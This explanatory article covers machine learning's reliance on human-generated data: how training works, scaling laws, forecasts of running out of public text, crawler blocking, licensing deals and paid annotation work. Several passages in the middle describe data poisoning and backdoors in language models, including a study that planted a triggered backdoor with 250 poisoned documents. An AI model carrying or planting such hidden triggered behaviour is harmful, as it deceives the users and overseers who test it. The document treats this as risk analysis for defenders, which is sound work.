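# Machine learning's dependence on large human-generated datasets: scarcity, suppliers, contamination and poisoning

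## How machine learning came to depend on human-made data

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs work out their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most of the examples come from people, who took the photographs, wrote the web pages, books and computer code, and judged which of two chatbot answers was better. The leading systems need very large amounts of this material. An image classifier from 2012 needed about a million photographs, and a language model today needs trillions of words.

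This dependence exposes developers to several risks. The data can run short, and the firm or website that supplies them can stop doing so. Mistakes in the data pass into the model, and an attacker can plant false examples to make it fail. Armed forces, hospitals and power companies face the same risks when they adopt these models.

### Learning from examples

To build a program that sorts photographs into categories, developers first collect pictures and label each with the answer a person gives, such as "tank" or "beagle". LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review for the journal *Nature*, call this supervised learning and describe it as the most common form of machine learning. The program is usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. The network takes in a picture and produces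 a probability for each category. Training software then computes a penalty, called the loss, which is normally minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the labelled category. For a picture labelled "tank", a probability of 0.2 on that category gives a loss of 1.61, while a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. The software uses calculus to find which direction to change each parameter to lower the loss, and adjusts them all slightly before moving on to more pictures. After many rounds, the network can also classify pictures from outside the collection, provided they resemble the ones inside it.

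This procedure does not check whether a label is correct. A picture of a tank labelled "truck" shifts the parameters towards "truck" just as a correct label would shift them towards "tank".

ImageNet did more than any other dataset to establish the method. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers built the edition used in a yearly competition. They searched for images online using the name of each category, in English and in translation, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to confirm that each picture showed the right thing. Because workers make mistakes and disagree, several voted on each image. The researchers had at least ten people vote on each image in an initial sample from every category, and used the results to decide how much agreement to require for the rest.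 Confirming that a picture showed a Burmese cat might take five voters, far more than confirming that it showed a cat of any kind. The finished edition had 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 categories, compared with about 20,000 images in 20 categories for an earlier competition. When the team rechecked 1,500 of its test images by hand, it found five wrong labels.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a 2012 paper by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, described a network with 60 million parameters trained on an earlier edition of this dataset. The network almost halved the error rate in object recognition, and much of the field switched to large networks and large datasets.

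A language model learns in nearly the same way, except that nobody has to label anything. Software cuts text into tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The model receives a stretch of text and produces a probability for every token that might come next, and the token the writer used serves as the label. Given "the ship left harbour at", the model might assign 0.3 to "dawn"; if the writer used "dawn", the loss is 1.20. A single page yields hundreds of these exercises without any labelling, which is a large part of why language models could grow so far beyond image classifiers. Several people inspected each ImageNet photograph, but no group of people could read a trillion tokens, so nobody looks at most of the text.

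### What people supply at each stage

Developers train a modern language model in stages, and people contribute something different at each. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, teaches the model to predict the next token in huge amounts of mostly public text: books, reference works, computer code and above all web crawls, which are automated copies of many web pages. Most people who wrote this text did not know they were contributing to a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that anyone, including adversaries, can alter parts of the public web. Pretraining produces a foundation model, a large model that others can adapt to many tasks. It continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, and may well answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on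 the web.

Everything after that is post-training. In fine-tuning, developers continue training on a smaller, chosen dataset. For some of this data, a person writes an instruction and a good reply to it, or a polite refusal if the request is dangerous, and the model learns to predict the reply token by token. For the rest, a person reads two answers and marks the better one. Developers commonly use these ratings to train a second network, a reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. The usual formula sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a 2-point lead for A gives about 88%. The developers then adjust the language model towards answers that score well, so the tastes and errors of a limited group of raters can affect every user of the product. Souly and colleagues note that this data often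 comes from outside contractors and that an adversary could become one, though researchers have studied the feasibility of this much less than they have studied tampering with the web.

Training against a score is already a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In its newer uses, people supply tasks with grading rules, such as a mathematics problem and its answer, a programming exercise and its tests, or a checklist for a legal memorandum. Many current models also work as agents, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines as systems that act, observe the effects and adapt to the feedback. Somebody has to build places for these agents to practise, such as a mock company network. Verifiable rewards, which are scores that an automatic check computes, reduce the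 need for people to judge each answer. Somebody still has to choose the problems and write correct checks, or write software that does both, and a faulty test rewards faulty programs much as a wrong label teaches a wrong category.

### How much data a model needs

Pretraining accounts for most of the volume. Until 2022 developers spent extra computing power mainly on bigger models and left the data at around 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked whether that was the best use of a fixed budget. Training a model of *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so with the budget fixed, a model twice the size gets half the text. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted the final loss with a formula:

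L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*E* is the loss that would remain with a perfect model and unlimited text. The second term is the penalty for a finite model, and the third is the penalty for finite data. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. It estimated that a model with 10 billion parameters should be trained on 205 billion tokens, which is the source of the rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. The test was Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same computing budget as an older model, Gopher, which had four times the parameters and about a fifth of the text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad set of exam questions, against 60.0% for Gopher.

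For a model with 13 billion parameters, the rule gives 20 × 13 billion = 260 billion tokens, the amount Souly and colleagues used for their largest model. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is almost 200 billion words, or about two million books of 100,000 words each. With the published constants (A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), the formula gives a penalty of 0.15 for the model's finite size and 0.26 for its finite data. Extra text would therefore improve even a model that follows the rule more than the same proportional increase in size would. Ten times the text would reduce the data penalty to about 0.14.

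The optimum is not always 20. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports an optimum of 10 to 12 for its own models and datasets. In practice, developers have deliberately gone far above 20.

Their main reason is the computation needed to run a finished model, which the rule leaves out. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added it as about 2*N* operations for each token that a model reads or writes in use. If a developer expects 2 trillion tokens of use, a 13-billion-parameter model would need 5.2 × 10²² operations to process them and a 7-billion-parameter model 2.8 × 10²². The smaller model has to train on more text to reach the same quality, which offsets some of the difference, but Sardana and colleagues estimate that it still saves 1.7 × 10²² operations, or 17% of the lifetime total. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining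 Compute-Optimal* (2026) adds that long training is also worthwhile when users will sample many answers from a model to the same question.

This works only if additional text keeps improving the model. Sardana and colleagues tested this by training 47 models, taking the smallest to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the loss was still falling at the end. It fell more slowly than formulas fitted at ordinary token-to-parameter ratios predict, so the 0.14 above is probably optimistic.

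| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 2 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 290 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 9 billion | 8 trillion | 890 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |

These are not outliers. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, checked the figures for 257 pretrained models. Among dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, the median was 1,040 tokens per parameter for models with 1 to 10 billion parameters and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion. At 210 tokens per parameter, a 13-billion-parameter model trains on 2.7 trillion tokens, about ten times what the rule prescribes. The counts include repeats, since many developers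 train on their best sources several times, so the amount of distinct text is smaller. Even so, developers want models that are cheap to run, and this has greatly increased demand for the limited supply of human-written text.

### Four risks

Scarcity means that not enough suitable data exists for training, or that a developer cannot get enough of it. It can affect a whole field, as when the public web grows more slowly than language models' need for training data. It can also affect a single task, as when few photographs exist of a vehicle that an enemy fielded last month. Supplier dependence means relying on an outsider for data, labels or a pretrained model. The outsider may go bankrupt, raise the price, withdraw permission or do careless work.

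Contamination and data poisoning are problems with the content of data a developer already has. Contamination is unwanted material that nobody put there to harm the model, such as wrong labels, or test questions that have leaked into the training text. Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change what a model learns. A poisoner may want the model to perform badly, or may want to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only in the presence of a trigger (a word, a pattern or a circumstance) and so escapes ordinary testing. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in a 13-billion-parameter model using 250 poisoned documents.

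The risks worsen one another. A developer short of data turns to more outside suppliers and to unvetted sources, which lets in more errors and gives attackers more places to tamper with the data.

Accidental and deliberate errors can look identical in a file, since a tired worker and a saboteur may both label a tank "truck", but they differ in where they fall. If ImageNet's training photographs have the same error rate as its test photographs, about 4,000 of them have wrong labels. Scattered over 1,000 categories, that is about four in each, among roughly a thousand correct ones, which will hardly affect the network's performance. An attacker who could change 4,000 labels could falsify three entire categories. Majority voting also protects better against accidents than attacks, because it works well when workers err independently but poorly when several of them have agreed on the wrong answer.

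### Early warnings

US defence and intelligence officials raised most of these points in public in November 2018. Breaking Defense's *Big Bad Data* reported warnings from three of them about datasets that were too small, badly labelled or falsified. Todd Myers, automation lead at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, said that "even Google doesn't have enough labeled training data". Deborah Frincke, research director of the National Security Agency, said that agencies could borrow algorithms from industry fairly easily but found data harder to share. She also wanted experienced specialists in subjects such as camouflage or enemy radio signals to work with programmers to establish what was true. Her agency had begun letting analysts mark a system's findings thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so its users were also supplying data to improve the model.

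Brian Sadler of the Army Research Laboratory worried that an opponent who knows what data a system learned from could work out its blind spots and design a deception to exploit them. This requires only seeing the data, whereas poisoning requires the ability to change them. Both are easier because good data are scarce and many developers use the same widely shared datasets as a result.

In *Poison in the Well* (2021), Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, identified three kinds of resource that developers share: datasets, pretrained models, and libraries of ready-made code. When Google rebuilt its translation service on neural networks, the code shrank from 500,000 lines to 500, because those 500 lines relied on a vast stock of existing code, data and earlier training. Sharing saves developers a great deal of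 work, but a flaw in one popular resource spreads to every product that uses it, and developers can hardly find out who contributed to all the parts.

Lohn's simplest case is a data collector who relabels a picture of a fighter jet as "passenger jet". Pretrained models worried him more because they often come without their training data, and a buyer is unlikely to guess which pattern might trigger a backdoor. He distinguished between accidental and deliberate flaws in the libraries. Their millions of lines of code will contain honest mistakes for an attacker to find, and some of their thousands of contributors could add flaws deliberately. Lohn also discussed dependence on suppliers. After US sanctions forced the code-sharing site GitHub to restrict access in some countries, China began building rivals to it, and he feared that these could become another channel for tampered resources.

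Lohn's evidence that hostile states would attempt such attacks came from conventional software, where Russian and Chinese hackers had repeatedly corrupted products at the source. For poisoned data and models, he could cite only researchers' demonstrations. In one, a pair of glasses fooled a face-recognition system, and in another, altered pictures of frogs made a classifier mistake planes for frogs. Lohn conceded that nobody could say exactly how serious the danger was, and his top recommendation was to find new attacks before adversaries did.

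## How much human text there is and when it runs short

The officials who gave warnings in 2018 lacked data for particular tasks. Developers of language models had the whole public web, and its size began to matter only as their training runs approached it. The best-known estimate of when they will reach it comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Its paper *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) compared the stock of public human-written text with the growth of training datasets. The figures below come from the heavily revised 2024 version. The stock "runs out" in the year when a single training run needs all of it. Later models can still learn from the same text, but datasets cannot keep growing at the old pace.

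### Measuring the stock

Nobody has a list of every web page, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated the size of Google's index from word counts. They chose 100 words whose frequency they knew from a large sample of clean web pages, and looked up how many results Google reported for each. If a word appears on one page in a thousand in the sample and Google reports 250 million results, the index holds about 250 billion pages. The 100 answers scattered widely, with a median of 250 billion and a 95% range from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. For the length of a page they used Common Crawl, an organisation that publishes web crawls, where the average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text. A token takes up about 4 bytes, so:

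250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

A simulation that varied each input over its plausible range gave a somewhat higher median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 to 2,100 trillion. As a check, the team also estimated the amount of text from what internet users upload instead of from web pages. Users uploaded an estimated 180 to 500 trillion tokens in 2024, and adding up all earlier years gives 3,100 trillion. That total is an upper limit because it includes text that search engines can't reach.

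Much of the raw text is useless for training. One group of researchers got its best model after cutting a web crawl to a tenth of its size, while others discarded much less. Villalobos and colleagues put the usable share at 10 to 40%. They then multiplied the usable amount by three to five, because a model can learn from the same page more than once. The middle of these ranges gives 510 × 0.2 × 3.9 ≈ 400 trillion tokens, the figure in the paper's charts. In their summary of the revision, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) give about 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion. Both figures include repeats, and the distinct text comes to only 75 to 100 trillion tokens.

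The adjustments for quality and repetition are the least certain part of the estimate. In 2022 the same researchers assumed that good training text was about half books, papers and other curated material, so they estimated a stock of only 10 trillion tokens, which would run out in 2024. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could outperform curated collections, which raised the estimated stock of good text fivefold. Evidence on repeating text in training raised it by another factor of two to five. The central estimate of when the text would run out moved from 2024 to 2028, although the web had hardly changed.

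### Working out the date

To project demand, Villalobos and colleagues looked at about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024 and found that datasets had grown 2.4-fold a year, to around 10 trillion tokens for the largest. They averaged this trend with a projection based on computing power. A training run that uses *C* operations and follows the rule of 20 tokens per parameter has a dataset of √(20*C*/6) tokens. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, a size they expected in 2028, would need about 400 trillion tokens.

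A shorter calculation gives nearly the same answer. A dataset of *D* tokens that grows by a factor *g* each year reaches *D* × *g*^t after *t* years. Setting this equal to the stock *S* and solving for *t* gives:

t = ln(S/D) / ln(g)

Meta trained Llama 3, released in April 2024, on 15 trillion tokens. If the stock of human text is 300 trillion tokens, 20 times as much, and training sets grow 2.5-fold each year, they would match the stock in ln(20)/ln(2.5), or about 3.3 years, around the summer of 2027.

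The date when text runs short depends on how fast datasets grow and how developers train their models. Epoch AI's later page on dataset sizes gives a growth rate of 3.7 times a year for language models, and 1.5 would be a marked slowdown. Overtraining, which means using more than 20 tokens per parameter, makes text run short sooner. With computing power fixed, a developer who multiplies the ratio of tokens to parameters by *k* divides the model's size by √*k* and multiplies the dataset's size by √*k*. The table shows how many years pass before one training run needs 300 trillion tokens, if developers start from 15 trillion and then raise the ratio.

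| Yearly growth (g) | Ratio unchanged | Ratio 5 times higher | Ratio 100 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7.4 | 5.4 | 1.7 |
| 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 3.7 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.5 |

Epoch's fuller model behaves the same way. Fivefold overtraining moves its projected date from 2028 to 2027, and hundredfold overtraining moves it to 2025. For comparison, Meta overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 about tenfold.

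The published range of 2026 to 2032 is an 80% interval, and the formula roughly reproduces its edges. Starting from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, the formula gives 2026 for a stock of 100 trillion and threefold yearly growth, and 2031 for a stock of 1,000 trillion and 1.9-fold growth. Because demand grows exponentially, errors in the stock have a limited effect on the date. At *g* = 2.5, ten times as much text lasts only two and a half years longer. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that private text from closed platforms and messaging apps could raise the raw total to about 3,000 trillion tokens, which would delay the date by about a year and a half, but they call using it a grave violation of privacy. The forecast does not subtract pages whose owners now block crawlers.

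### How often a model can reread the same text

The multiplier of three to five comes from experiments by Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, some on fresh text and some on several passes (epochs) over a smaller amount. Their 8.7-billion-parameter model finished with a loss only 0.5% higher after four passes over 44 billion tokens than after one pass over 178 billion. To describe the declining value of repeats, they replaced the number of training tokens in the scaling formula with a smaller "effective" number:

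D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

*U* is the amount of distinct text, *R* is the number of repeats after the first pass, and *R** is a constant estimated at about 15. Four passes (*R* = 3) are worth 3.7 times the distinct text, nearly as much as four times the amount of fresh text. Sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times, and the limit is 16 times, however many passes are made. Epoch kept only the lower part of this range because further passes require a great deal of computing for very little gain.

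In this formula, another pass may not help, but it never makes the model worse. Real models do get worse, because they start to overfit, memorising the wording of their training text instead of learning patterns that hold elsewhere. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in models trained for 44 passes. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to *R* × *N*/*U*, so it is largest for a big model with little text. They tested the change by training the models that each formula recommended. For 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed computing budget, the older formula recommended 950 million parameters and seven passes, and the new one recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model reached a lower loss, 2.88 against 2.96.

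Earlier studies disagree about whether the limit is three, four or sixteen passes. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, resolve much of the disagreement by measuring how much fresh text would have had the same effect as a given set of repeats. A second pass was worth 87 to 102% of fresh text in all their main tests. The average repeat fell to half the value of fresh text after four or five passes when total training came to 20 tokens per parameter or less, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. Text can therefore be repeated more when a small model is trained for a long time. With the distinct text fixed at a billion tokens, the best number of passes dropped from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Earlier researchers found different trends because they held different quantities fixed.

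These measurements also support Epoch's multiplier of three to five. If repeats are worth half as much as fresh text, five passes yield 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times the distinct text, and ten passes yield 5.5 times. But Chai and Xiong took most of their measurements on models with at most 361 million parameters, and the largest models today have more than a thousand times as many.

How developers spread the repeats also matters. Muennighoff and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which repeating just 0.1% of the data 100 times did significant damage, and Chai and Xiong found that replaying one portion several times in a row was worse than cycling through the whole collection. A developer who relies heavily on a few excellent sources reaches the limit of useful repetition long before running out of web text.

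Better training methods can get more out of the same text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens and assumed unlimited computing power. They applied much stronger weight decay, a standard guard against overfitting that pulls parameters towards zero, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much data to match their best result. Their projections suggest that the gain persists with larger datasets, but 200 million tokens is tiny beside a commercial training run. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) favours a different kind of language model when data is limited, one that learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a passage instead of always predicting the next one.

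### What has happened since 2024

Epoch's page on the forecast still carries the figures of 2024. Developers have meanwhile published enough dataset sizes for a partial check.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (70B) | Meta | April 2024 | 15 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | April 2025 | about 40 trillion |
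| Qwen3 | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 trillion |
| GLM 4.5 | Zhipu AI | August 2025 | 23 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 33 trillion |
| Motif 3 | Motif | 2026 | 12.5 trillion |

The figures up to 2025 come from Epoch AI's list, except the one for Llama 4 Scout. That figure, about 40 trillion tokens, is Meta's own, as quoted by Tramel, who keeps a tracker of pretraining runs; Epoch AI lists 30 trillion. The 2026 figures come from the developers' technical reports, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026).

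Between April 2024 and April 2025 the largest figure in the table rose 2.7-fold, slightly faster than the forecast assumed. Growth then slowed, at least among developers who publish their numbers. If datasets had grown 2.5-fold a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, they would have reached 94 trillion by April 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, used about a third of that. DeepSeek's datasets grew about 1.7-fold a year between its two versions. Restarting the formula from 33 trillion tokens in mid-2026 puts exhaustion in late 2028 if growth returns to 2.5-fold a year, and in 2030 if it stays at 1.7-fold. Both dates fall inside Epoch's range. The scenario of hundredfold overtraining, with exhaustion in 2025, looks wrong for these developers.

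Epoch AI lists 150 trillion training tokens for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It seems to have inferred this figure from the computation used in training. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations, and the model uses about 5.1 billion parameters on each token, so the 6*ND* formula gives 160 trillion tokens. Some of the computation probably went into post-training, and the total may include repeated or machine-written text. If the figure is nearly right, though, OpenAI has already trained a model on more tokens than the usable public web contains once duplicates are removed.

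Computing power is again the best guide to how much data other secretive developers use. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If all of that was pretraining, at 20 tokens per parameter, the dataset would be 41 trillion tokens, close to the largest published datasets. The computing power behind frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, which implies that datasets grow by √5, or 2.2-fold, a year. Overtraining would raise the total and using much of the computing power for post-training would lower it, so the leading American companies' datasets could be well above or below these estimates.

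The technical reports also show where developers now look for text. DeepSeek enlarged its multilingual collection, prioritized scientific papers and other long documents, and filtered out web pages that software had generated in bulk. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Moonshot, another Chinese developer, built Kimi K2.5 by training its earlier Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed images and text. These steps would make sense if another general web crawl added less than it used to, but each has other benefits, and they don't prove that the companies had exhausted the ordinary web.

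Opinions about the consequences differ. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2023 that there was a 10% chance that a data shortage would halt the growth of AI systems. Lovelace and colleagues, referring to high-quality text, write that "Data, not compute, is the bottleneck". According to Kim and colleagues, web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold.

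### Why models kept improving

Models improved very quickly between 2024 and 2026 while the stock of public text barely grew. Villalobos and colleagues had expected developers to find substitutes before the text ran out, and did not predict that progress would stop. In a June 2024 PBS news story, *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out*, co-author Tamay Besiroglu warned only that past the limit "you can't really scale up your models efficiently anymore".

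Developers had not yet used all the existing human text, so they could expand their datasets from 15 trillion tokens to 30 or 40 trillion without any growth in the stock. This expansion is therefore not evidence of what happens once a developer has used all of it. Much of the improvement in models over the same period came from other sources, including synthetic data and post-training with verifiable rewards. Developers can also enlarge the model while keeping the text fixed. Epoch's calculation suggests that with 300 trillion tokens, this would yield gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in computing power before they level off.

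A stronger version of the objection is that more general text would help little anyway. In the scaling formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, finite data adds 0.26 to a model's loss at 260 billion tokens, 0.08 at 15 trillion and 0.04 at 300 trillion. If the formula holds that far beyond the experiments behind it, developers had gained most of the benefit by 2024, and using all the remaining text would lower the loss by only about 0.05. That is a good reason to doubt that running out of text will have a dramatic effect. But the loss is averaged over all kinds of text, so it would barely change if a model learned Basque grammar or the ways a particular turbine can fail.

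### Shortages that do not wait for the web to run out

For many purposes, such as training models in smaller languages, data ran short long ago, regardless of when general text runs out. Muennighoff and colleagues point out that a standard web collection, once filtered, contains on the order of 100 million tokens each of Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 5 million parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model would need 160 billion tokens, 1,600 times as many. By their formula, training on the same text sixteen times would be equivalent to having about ten times as much text, and probably less in so large a model. Developers compensate by training on many languages together, so that the model learns facts and reasoning from languages with more text, but it still has few examples of how people write the smaller language.

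Some collections cannot grow. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes language models trained only on Polish text from before 1918, a corpus of 3.1 billion words. Its developers found that the amount of text limited the size of the model. At 349 million parameters, they had 19.2 distinct tokens per parameter, almost exactly the usual ratio, and they had to repeat text to train larger models.

Experts produce new work every day, but it is scarce as training data because much of it stays in company files and patient records, and published papers usually omit the failed attempts and the reasoning between steps. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists good code, mathematics and medical data among the areas of acute shortage, alongside languages other than English. Paying people to produce more data helps with expert work but would not with general text, because of the amount needed.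 Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. A useful set of expert solutions can be far smaller. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model improved more on hard mathematics and science questions when fine-tuned on 200 worked solutions, repeated many times, than when fine-tuned for the same number of steps on a larger set seen once. In further pretraining on mathematical text, Kim and colleagues' methods did better with 4 billion tokens than ordinary training did with 73 billion. Both results concern models that had already learned a great deal from general text.

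Spending more on data or repeating it in training helps little with rare events. If a type of power failure has happened only twice, a model trained for a hundred passes on two carefully labelled recordings will mostly memorise those two failures. Armed forces face an extreme case, since the combat they most need to prepare for may not have happened yet. A larger web crawl adds more accounts of the same few events, and no one can tell from the token count alone whether the added text contains new information.

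## The firms and websites that supply training data

Forecasts of when text will run out include all public text, whether or not its owners let developers use it. Many owners now charge for access to their pages or block the crawlers that collect them. Post-training data, such as expert answers and practice tasks, often comes from specialised firms that hire people to write it. A developer can therefore lose access to existing data if a website blocks its crawler or a competitor buys its supplier.

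### Web text

Common Crawl, a small American non-profit founded in 2007, is the closest thing the field has to a shared source of training data. Each of its releases covers billions of web pages and is free to download. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) lists 499 billion tokens of data for GPT-3, of which 410 billion came from filtered Common Crawl pages. Stefan Baack of the Mozilla Foundation examined 47 language models for *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024) and found that at least 64% used some version of Common Crawl's data. If Common Crawl stopped, the old copies would stay in circulation and the largest companies would still have their own crawlers, but university groups and small firms would have no easy substitute for new pages.

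Website owners use robots.txt, a short text file that lists which programs may visit which pages, to ask crawlers to stay away. An owner can turn away OpenAI's crawler and still admit Google's search crawler, but compliance is voluntary. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) checked these files and the terms of service for 14,000 web domains that feed common training collections, including C4, a cleaned-up version of a Common Crawl release. In the year from 2023 to 2024, owners fully closed about 5% of C4's tokens to AI crawlers, and about 28% of its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service, which crawlers do not read, restricted 45% of C4.

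These losses barely change the date when text runs out. If a share *b* of the stock disappears while datasets grow by a factor *g* each year, the date comes ln(1/(1 − b))/ln(g) years earlier. At 2.5-fold growth, losing 5% of the stock brings it three weeks closer, and losing 45% brings it eight months closer. The damage to quality is greater, because the sites that block crawlers are often the well-edited ones, such as newspapers. Blocking also makes a collection out of date, because a newspaper that blocked crawlers in 2024 still appears in older crawls but adds nothing about later events. Today's blocking rates are probably higher than those of 2024. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on sites that newly joined its service, and offered some owners a way to charge crawlers for each visit.

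Other owners sell access. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay the forum site Reddit about $60 million a year, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that May that News Corp's agreement with OpenAI could bring the publisher more than $250 million over five years. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, signed agreements with both Google and OpenAI. The forum companies are paid for text that their users wrote for free. Wikipedia remains free to copy, but the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, reported in April 2025 that bandwidth for image and video downloads had grown by 50% since January 2024, mainly because of automated programs. A licence gives a developer lawful and orderly access, but it puts a price on a resource that was free, and the owner can raise that price at every renewal. Large companies can afford this more easily than small ones.

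American courts have begun to decide what a developer may take without a licence. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought, but not build a permanent library of pirated ones. That September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. Also in June, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, but wrote that authors with better evidence of harm to their sales could often win. Another court had already ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing research service. These rulings depended on how the developer had obtained the text and whether its product competed with the source.

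The Anthropic settlement compensated authors for past copying and did not license future training, so it does not set a price for data. Its rate of $3,000 a book would be prohibitive for training. A 100,000-word book holds about 133,000 tokens, so a trillion tokens would cost about $22 billion, and the largest published datasets contain more than 30 trillion. Buying and scanning a printed copy, as Anthropic also did, costs a tiny fraction of $3,000.

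### Paid human work

Developers or their suppliers pay people to produce much of the data for post-training. In 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese feature on the trade, Chirag Mahapatra, a vice-president of the data firm Mercor, recalled that workers in the early marketplaces sorted spam or marked stop signs in photographs. Workers later compared chatbot answers, and firms now recruit people with doctorates and mathematics olympiad medallists to write out solutions and grading rules.

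Verifiable rewards work well for software, but no automatic check can determine whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good. AI companies have therefore spent billions of dollars paying professionals to define good work in detail. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) explains this practice in a Chinese-language account of the people who do the work.

A typical order now has three parts: a task, a simulated workplace and a method of grading. 硅星人 gives the example of a manager who writes only that he wants to see someone in Shanghai next week. The model has to use messages and a calendar to work out whom he means and when both are free, then arrange the trip. The supplier builds a mailbox, calendar and booking system that respond to the model's actions, and resets them before each new attempt. Experts then list the conditions for doing the task well, sometimes more than a hundred. 硅星人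 reports prices in China of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a single record of how a user worked through something, and about 10,000 yuan for a complete workplace task. Training teams told the outlet that 10,000 to 100,000 good examples could make a model quite strong in a narrow field. Ten thousand of the cheaper records would cost 10 to 30 million yuan.

Scale AI and Surge AI supplied much of the labour behind the first chatbots. Scale recruited workers through a platform called Remotasks, and Surge used one called Data Annotation Tech. According to *Feeding the machine*, Data Annotation Tech was more selective and paid around $30 an hour. Mercor started in 2023 as a recruitment site for engineers and switched to training data after AI developers kept asking it for experts. About 30,000 people work through it each week.

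### Interruption, hidden intermediaries and poor work

One of Mercor's workers, whom 凤凰网 calls Katya, had lost her work in content marketing to AI. She answered an advertisement for copywriting work from a company called Crossing Hurdles, which sent her to Mercor, where a program interviewed her. She joined several hundred people who were writing questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and long lists of criteria for judging answers. Other workers then reviewed the results. Her managers called the buyer only "the client" and did not explain what the project was for. The project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled.

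A buyer can lose its supply of data without warning, as Katya lost her income, if the supplier fails or the two have a dispute. The buyer may own everything the supplier has delivered, but it doesn't employ the trained workers who produced it. A replacement supplier has to find people with the same expertise and teach them the same grading rules before its data will match the old data.

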